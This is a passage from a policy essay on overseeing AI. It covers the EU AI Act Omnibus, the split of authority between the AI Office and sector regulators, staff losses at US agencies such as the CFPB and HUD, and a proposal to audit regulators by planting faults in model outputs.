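The central part of the system therefore started first. For at least 16 months, the AI Office can fine a developer over its model while the Central Bank of Ireland cannot enforce the high-risk rules against a lender. The reasons given in the Omnibus are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Act is expected to take full effect in 2028.

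If the lender puts its system into service before December 2027, the high-risk duties will not apply until the system's design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not settle whether replacing the underlying model counts as such a change. It surely should in this lender's case, because a model update caused the refusals.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The ban covers a general-purpose system if such material is a foreseeable result and the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards.

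### Machinery moved, medical devices did not

The sharpest dispute was over which law should take precedence for products. Machinery moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the machinery law now governs AI in machines. Medical devices stayed in Section A, where both the AI Act and device law apply. In December 2025 the Commission had separately proposed moving them to Section B as part of a revision of device law.

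Those who wanted sector law to prevail, including manufacturers' associations such as MedTech Europe, argued that their products already go through demanding assessments. A company that makes surgical robots has to analyse risks, keep technical files and report accidents under device law. Repeating much of this work under the AI Act costs money, and two authorities may interpret similar requirements differently. Expertise is another good argument for sector law, since an inspector who has spent 20 years on industrial presses knows how workers reach around a guard, and a general AI authority would have to learn this.

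Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus did far too little to meet such complaints. In Raposo's view, the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly give Brussels more time.

Those who feared gaps replied that product law was written for physical hazards. The Omnibus itself lists risks that the AI Act covers in addition, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. Device law, for instance, requires clinical evidence that a triage product works, but a product can perform well overall and still fail Spanish speakers. The AI Act's requirement to examine data for bias makes it more likely that someone will check for such failures.

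The compromise for machinery was to copy the AI requirements into the machinery law, which the Commission must do by 2 August 2028, with protection consistent with the AI Act. The provisions to be copied include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports, all of which bind the manufacturer. They do not include the AI Act's duties on deployers. Article 77 also no longer applies, so an equality body cannot use it to get the documents on a machine that works badly for some employees. Workplace safety law will cover most injuries, and cases of this kind may be rare, but the gap concerns the sort of harm that a safety engineer is least likely to look for.

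For medical devices and the rest of Section A, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements it can relax because the product law already protects people equally well. This seems the better method, because the Commission has to compare the two laws requirement by requirement before removing anything. Its weakness is that the Commission compares only the texts, and inspectors applying equivalent wording may still look for different faults.

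### The comparison with banking law

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the EU's national bank supervisors, compared the Act's high-risk requirements with banking and payments law, using credit scoring as its case. In November 2025 it reported that it had found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need to rewrite its own guidelines, though it expected that banks would need to make some effort to fit the two sets of rules together.

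The result is plausible because the AI Act makes specific provision for banks. A bank can meet several of the Act's requirements on quality management and monitoring by following the governance rules that already apply to it. The EBA had already told banks, in its 2020 lending guidelines, to understand their automated models and guard against bias in them.

A finding that the AI Act and banking law do not contradict each other is little evidence that a bank supervisor will detect unfair loan refusals. Banking law mainly exists to keep banks solvent, and American bank supervisors with the same priority were slow to act on unfair mortgages before 2008. The AI Act gives financial supervisors the added job of overseeing banks' AI, but it also requires them to report anything relevant to a bank's soundness to the European Central Bank. A lender that turns away creditworthy Spanish speakers is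 a little less profitable but no less safe, so these reports would not draw attention to the refusals.

Some countries, such as the Netherlands, have one authority supervise banks' soundness and another their treatment of customers, and it matters a good deal which of them examines credit scores. The Central Bank of Ireland does both jobs, so its management will decide how much time to give the new work.

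### What the member states chose

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but by early 2026 only nine of the 27 had formally done so. Most planned to divide the work among two to 14 bodies, while Poland and Lithuania chose a single body each. The delay persisted, and in July the Omnibus gave it as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats the variety of national approaches as a strength. It contrasts Spain, which created a central AI agency, with Finland, which spread oversight across its existing sector regulators. Spain's agency will have to learn each field, and Finland's regulators will need people who can test a model. If each of the 27 member states had ten authorities and each authority needed two such people, the EU would need 540 of them.

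Ireland's government calls its approach a distributed model. In September 2025 it named 15 existing bodies as competent authorities, a term that covers both bodies that police the market and bodies that authorise outside assessors. The 15 include the Central Bank, the Health Products Regulatory Authority, the Data Protection Commission, the Health and Safety Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission. A new national AI office, which the government planned to open by 1 August 2026, was to coordinate them, deal with the EU institutions and give them access to a central pool of technical experts.

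On paper, this is close to the hub Google proposed for the United States. It should work well for the lender and the hospital, because the Central Bank and the Health Products Regulatory Authority already know these businesses. They could borrow an evaluator when refusals or missed emergencies started rising.

Housing fits less well, because the Residential Tenancies Board, which settles disputes between Irish landlords and tenants, is not among the 15. The Workplace Relations Commission is on the list, and it also hears complaints of housing discrimination, including from tenants whom landlords refuse because they receive housing assistance. It would quickly recognise the fault in SafeRent's score. But the government listed it for its work on employment, and unless Ireland also makes it responsible for tenant-screening software, it will use its knowledge of housing only when a tenant complains.

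Ireland also named its Environmental Protection Agency as one of nine bodies with rights under Article 77. The agency can ask a market surveillance authority for documents on AI systems when it needs them for its work on fundamental rights. It could use this power for an AI system that runs a waterworks. The market surveillance authority would probably have no documents on the consultancy's drafting tool, because the Act does not require the supplier to produce any.

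### The case for a full EU agency

Pavlidis (2026) argues for a full EU agency for AI. The AI Office is part of the Commission, has no legal personality or budget of its own, and belongs to the department that also promotes the European AI industry. An agency would have its own director and budget, so it would be harder for a commissioner to slow down an investigation during a trade dispute.

An agency could also give sector experts a vote in its decisions, which the AI Office does not have to do. At the European Medicines Agency, for example, national regulators nominate the members of the main scientific committee, and specialists from national agencies do much of the assessment. A similar committee for AI could include a bank examiner, a device specialist and someone from an equality body, and it could vote on a credit product before the agency closed the case. This would fix the main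 weakness of the amended Article 75, which requires the AI Office to consult but does not say clearly when.

There are two strong objections to creating an EU AI agency. The first is the time it would take. The Commission proposed an EU authority against money laundering in July 2021, and it will not begin supervising firms directly until 2028. An AI agency on that schedule would start supervising firms in the 2030s. The second objection is legal. EU case law since 1958 has restricted how much discretion the EU's institutions can give an agency. The Court of Justice relaxed the limit in 2014, when it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling in an emergency, but lawmakers would still have to define an AI agency's powers precisely. A smaller reform would keep the AI Office and require it to consult the relevant sector regulator before every decision on a system used in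 that regulator's field.

Neither reform would help if the AI Office had too few staff. The Commission reported that the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, before the Omnibus gave it sole responsibility for integrated systems and AI inside the largest platforms. The Omnibus entitles the office to "adequate resources" and calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but it sets no staffing number and leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget process. The office may recover enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, but it must pay for investigations that find no breach from its own budget.

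The Act is more specific about national authorities, each of which must have staff permanently available who understand AI, data protection, fundamental rights and risks to health and safety. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' resources. In a small regulator, one person may be expected to know all of these subjects.

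## Keeping expert staff and testing whether harms are found

A sector regulator can keep all its legal powers and still lose the staff who know how to use them. It can lose them because a central body has taken over part of its work, or because of layoffs, office moves or a change of leadership. Leaving powers with the sector regulator when authority is divided prevents only the first kind of loss.

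### How a regulator loses its specialists

Suppose Congress gives a central AI body sole authority over credit decisions that involve a general-purpose model and leaves all other lending to the bank supervisor, which has 20 fair-lending examiners.

1. More lenders adopt the model, so more refusals fall to the central body and the examiners have fewer cases.
2. Lenders stop sending the supervisor their files on those refusals, and complaints go to the central body.
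3. An examiner retires. Her manager cannot show enough work to justify a replacement, and nobody trains for the job.
4. The examiners who care most about discrimination cases leave for the central body, a bank or a consultancy.
5. A few years later the central body finds a 10-point gap in approvals and asks the supervisor whether the lender's cut-off justifies it. Nobody left at the supervisor has worked on such a case since the transfer.

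A supervisor can lose its expert staff without dismissing anyone. If it starts with 20 examiners, loses 15% of those remaining each year and replaces none, it will have 17 after one year and about ten after four. A review after the first year would probably conclude that the transfer had done no harm.

Sean Gailmard and John Patty explain the third and fourth steps in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), a mathematical model of why officials become experts. Learning a field takes effort, and much of what an official learns is of little use outside government. Officials who care about policy will make that effort only if they expect to act on what they learn and to stay long enough to make it worthwhile. A legislature that wants experts must therefore give them discretion and accept that they will sometimes use it in ways the legislature dislikes.

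In a simplified example with invented numbers, learning to analyse loan files takes an examiner 10 units of effort. Better decisions are worth 4 units a year to her, and she expects to stay five years. If her judgement settles the case, she gains 20 units, so the effort is worthwhile. If a central body follows her advice only 40% of the time, she gains 8, which is less than the effort required. She also gains only 8 if she keeps full authority but expects to lose her job after two years.

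The theory fits fair lending imperfectly, because banks and consultancies pay for these skills. An ambitious examiner might therefore learn them even if she had no discretion in her job, but she would then have little reason to stay.

Few examples of lost expertise have been measured. Britain gave up its separate trade policy when it joined the European Communities in 1973. When it needed one again after the 2016 referendum, its new trade department started with about 45 trade policy officials and recruited a former New Zealand diplomat as its chief negotiation adviser. The department had several hundred trade policy officials within about three years, so a government can rebuild a workforce if it is willing to pay. But Britain's power over trade had been at another level of government for four decades, and a transfer between two agencies in the same city may do less damage.

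### Staff losses in 2025 and 2026

The recent losses at American sector regulators had other causes. The Trump administration offered staff money to leave, planned mass layoffs and stopped much of the work.

GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the bureau lost 679 people, almost 40% of its staff, between January 2025 and July 2026. All retired or left voluntarily, because courts had blocked the layoffs. The bureau also closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and started one new enforcement case, whereas it had previously started between 8 and 56 a year.

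The bureau's own plan for further cuts is in a March memorandum by its deputy director, Gradler (2026), in *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*.

| Part of the bureau | Authorised posts, 2025 | In post, March 2026 | To keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision, which examines lenders | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Fair-lending office | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Research and regulations | 228 | 142 | 125 |
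| Legal | 87 | 60 | 60 |
| Whole bureau | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

GAO calls this a 67% cut because it counts from authorised posts, but it is a 53% cut from the number of staff in post in March. The bureau would keep most of the staff who write rules and everyone in its legal division, but fewer than a quarter of those who examine lenders and see their loan files. Gradler argues that four people are enough for the fair-lending office because the supervision and enforcement divisions do most of its work, but the plan would cut those divisions by 78% and 64%.

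In 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve to $466.8 million for 2026, less than the $526.4 million the bureau had budgeted for pay alone. But that budget covered 1,723 posts. At the same average cost, the 1,174 employees it had in March would cost about $359 million, leaving $108 million for non-pay expenses. The bureau spent $66 million on such expenses in the 13 months to January 2026, although it had stopped most of its contracts for part of that time. The new limit justifies a smaller bureau, but probably not one as small as the plan proposes.

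Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused on 19 June to let the cuts begin. In July the trial judge approved an agreement that pauses the dispute until the Senate confirms a new director or until 4 January 2027, whichever comes first.

The bureau's record resembles the first four steps of the lending example, although no other agency took its authority. The bureau's inspector general found that it had planned 64 examinations for 2026, compared with 200 completed in 2024 (Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations*, 2026). As of January, the bureau had not restarted its programme to train and qualify examiners. The third enforcement chief to resign within a year told staff there was no path forward for enforcement (National Mortgage News' *CFPB's enforcement chief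 resigns, citing 'no path' forward*). This fits Gailmard and Patty's theory, but the buyouts and the threat of layoffs would have driven people out anyway.

HUD's fair-housing office began 2025 with about 600 people, and about half left through a voluntary programme, according to a former official quoted by NOTUS. HUD's *Program Offices Salaries and Expenses* lists 313 staff at the end of the 2025 budget year and plans for 315 at the end of 2027, so the department does not intend to rebuild the office. In October 2025 HUD sent layoff notices to nearly 100 of the remaining investigators (Bloomberg's *HUD Issues Layoff Notices, Targeting Fair Housing Staff* (2025)). A judge paused the layoffs, and the law that ended that autumn's government shutdown cancelled them. Warren (2025), a senator's letter based on documents from HUD staff, alleges that the department's fair-housing legal office shrank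 from 31 people to 11, partly because HUD reassigned 13 lawyers to other work, a loss that would not show up in a count of all HUD's lawyers.

The FDA dismissed recently hired staff at its device centre in February 2025, including people who reviewed AI products, and within days asked many of them to return. In April the health department began cutting about 3,500 FDA jobs but said it would spare those who review drugs, devices and food. This exemption protected the people who judge applications, but not necessarily the scientists who develop the tests that reviewers rely on.

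In July 2025, the EPA announced that it would close its research office, which had about 1,500 staff. It had already said it would add more than 130 scientists and technical experts to its chemicals office, which had a backlog of overdue reviews. The move put these experts closer to decisions on new chemicals but left fewer people to study pollutants that no company has asked the agency to approve.

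An agency can regain its headcount before it regains its expertise. The Agriculture Department moved two research agencies from Washington to the Kansas City area in 2019, and most of the staff it asked to relocate left instead. GAO found that the agencies had largely regained their size within about two years, but their staff had much less experience. The CFPB has a similar plan to make all its staff work from Washington, but the plan is on hold until the bureau has a confirmed director.

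### What a plan that relies on existing regulators assumes

The White House's March recommendation to leave AI to existing regulators assumes that those regulators still have specialists, that the specialists still see cases, and that someone will answer when another agency reports a fault. Each assumption has become less safe since the start of 2025. *HUD's staffing cuts hurt certain housing services, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that housing organisations told GAO they now find it harder to reach HUD staff in time. *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (Bracken, 2026) reports that HUD lost 29% of its staff in 2025, and that users of its computer systems blamed slower service partly on the loss of staff with technical knowledge.

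This is a weak argument for moving the work to a central AI body, because the same president could cut that body's staff too. It is a better argument for including staffing numbers in the plan. A legislature could require each sector regulator to publish every year how many of its staff can analyse a loan file, a tenant score or a clinical error, and require a central body to fund posts in agencies that fall below a minimum.

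HUD relies on outside groups to find cases, so their funding matters too. The White House budget office released the 2026 funds for fair-housing work only on 28 July, almost ten months into the budget year, according to a letter from Rep. Al Green's office (2026).

### Ways for agencies to work together

A joint test team could have an engineer from the central body run 200 Spanish references through the model while a HUD investigator marks which errors would change a tenant's score. Neither could do both jobs alone. The Commerce Department's testing centre set up a joint task force in November 2024 with defence, energy and homeland security agencies and the National Institutes of Health, but the task force included no housing or bank regulator.

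**Secondments** are temporary postings to another employer. Von Knebel mainly discusses exchanges with industry, where the evidence is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, but commissioners who later take industry jobs become more supportive of industry in their last year in office. Exchanges between a central AI body and a sector regulator largely avoid this problem, but an agency with four fair-lending specialists cannot easily lend one for six months. Von Knebel also warns that borrowed expertise can make an agency more dependent unless the agency keeps what it learns, so an engineer posted to HUD should leave behind a test that its staff can run.

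A shared intake office would receive reports about AI from the public, deployers and developers, then route each one by type of harm. A report that a hospital's model gave a Spanish speaker bad advice would go to the FDA as a safety problem, to the health department's civil rights office as possible discrimination, and to the central body with the model's version number. A similar system has worked in aviation. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator and warned it of hazards. Pilots report their own mistakes partly because NASA cannot punish them.

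A single intake system can also fail everywhere at once. On 11 February 2025 the CFPB told the contractor for its complaint database that it was ending the contract. From then until 27 February, the system sent no complaints to companies. The staff responsible were under orders not to work and discovered the failure on 3 March, four days after it ended. A shared intake system therefore needs people who check every day that reports arrive.

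A sector regulator mainly needs to know when a model changed and what got worse. The developer could send the central body a notice with each update, and the central body could pass the date and the relevant test results to every regulator within a few days, at little cost. These notices will matter more as deployers adopt agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen the existing gaps between what the developer, the supplier of the finished system and the deployer each know.

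**Written agreements** between agencies should say who takes which cases, how quickly each agency must answer the other, who pays, and who decides if they disagree. GAO's 2023 guide to interagency collaboration lists eight practices: define common outcomes, ensure accountability, bridge different cultures, sustain leadership, clarify roles, include the relevant participants, pool resources and information, and keep written agreements up to date. The first two are the hardest to apply here. "Tell the affected regulators about a shared fault within seven days" is an outcome that an auditor can check, whereas "share information about AI" is only an activity. These agreements also last only as long as the agencies' leaders want them to. The CFPB has stopped taking part in joint examinations and enforcement with the states, even though no statute required it to stop.

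Britain has tried cooperation without a central regulator. Its competition, data protection and communications regulators founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the financial regulator joined in 2021. The forum has no powers of its own. Its members publish joint work plans and research, and the competition and data protection regulators worked together on Google's plan to remove tracking cookies from its browser. In April 2024 the forum used about £2 million from the government to open a one-year pilot service for companies whose questions about AI and digital products involved more than one regulator. It published anonymised answers for other companies to use.

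That is a modest burden in return for consistent advice, but the forum's published results mostly describe its activities and don't show whether its members found harms sooner. A House of Lords committee wanted Parliament to put the forum on a statutory footing, but the government declined. The forum's members also wouldn't cover most of the running example, because they include the financial regulator, which oversees the lender, but no housing, medicines or environmental regulator.

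### Planting faults

An auditor can test any of these arrangements by planting faults and seeing who finds them. In 2007 GAO investigators invented a company and obtained a licence for radioactive material from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 28 days. In 2015 undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to a leaked result. For AI, the auditor could proceed as follows:

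1. Get a test copy of the model from the developer, and connect it to replicas of the four deployers' systems.
2. Add one fault for each use and one that affects all four. A filter that alters the model's answers is easier to control than retraining.
3. Run invented cases through the replicas, and put the results where regulators would normally meet them, such as examination files, complaints, device reports and draft permits.
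4. Mix in results from an unaltered copy, so that a regulator who reports everything gets no credit for it.
5. Record who notices each fault, after how many days, and whether the report reaches someone able to act.

The exercise should not involve real applicants or patients. The head of each agency and its inspector general should know about it and be able to stop it, but the examiners should not know which files are invented.

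To meet Relins and Birks's objection about measuring accuracy, the auditor should plant errors that specialists would agree are wrong. The errors must also cause harms that the agency's current rules recognise. If the lending fault were an unintended disparity, a miss might only reflect the 2026 change to the credit rules. The lending fault below is instead a failure to count income from public assistance, which the credit statute protects by name.

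These are invented results from a 180-day exercise:

| Planted fault | First to notice | Day | Did the report reach someone able to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: counts public-assistance income as zero | Bank examiner | 34 | Yes, on day 41 |
| Housing: lowers scores for families with children | Tenants' group | 60 | No, HUD logged it but assigned nobody |
| Health: suggests an antacid for chest pain | Hospital nurse | 6 | Only at the hospital, which stopped using the tool and told no one |
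| Environment: gives average discharge as the peak | Nobody | – | – |
| All four: ignores the last paragraph of Spanish documents | Central evaluator | 3 | Two of the four regulators replied |

The system in the lending row works, although a large bank could wrongly refuse hundreds of applicants in 41 days. In housing, someone outside government recognised the harm and HUD received the report, so better detection would not have helped. HUD needs an investigator with time to open the file.

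The hospital acted fastest, but the tool would still be faulty at every other hospital using it. Hospitals should therefore have to report such faults, and perhaps be protected when they do.

An agency may miss a fault because it lacks expertise, or only because it lacks time or data. To find out which, the auditor can give the agency's hydrologist the permit and the engineering report and tell her that one figure is wrong. If she finds the error within an hour, the agency has the knowledge but did not use it. If she cannot, or if the agency no longer has a hydrologist, it has lost the expertise.

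The central evaluator found the common fault quickly, as it should, but two regulators did not reply, so its warning did not help the people they protect. If the regulators had found the fault first, each in its own field, the auditor would need to check whether anyone had connected their reports. If the central body alone had found all five faults, that would be evidence for giving it more authority, provided it could also explain which refusals were unlawful.

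Planting one fault in each field shows little about how well a regulator finds them. A regulator that finds 60% of such faults would miss a single one 40% of the time, but three in a row only about 6% of the time. Repeated exercises also allow a rough estimate of how many real faults go unnoticed. Suppose that over several years the auditor plants 20 lending faults and examiners find eight, or 40%. If they also found 30 real faults in that time, there were probably about 75 in all, and they missed 45. The estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier, examiners missed more than 45.

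Examiners would spend time on invented files during the exercise, and the CFPB planned only 64 examinations this year. Agencies might also learn to look for the kinds of fault the auditor plants, so the auditor should change them each time.

The auditor should run the test before any transfer of authority and every year afterwards. Suppose Congress moves oversight of AI lending decisions to a central body, and the bank examiners take 34 days to notice a fault before the transfer and 90 days three years later. Staff cuts across the government could explain some of the 56-day increase. If the hospital regulators kept their authority, had similar cuts and slowed by only ten days, the transfer probably caused most of the other 46 days.
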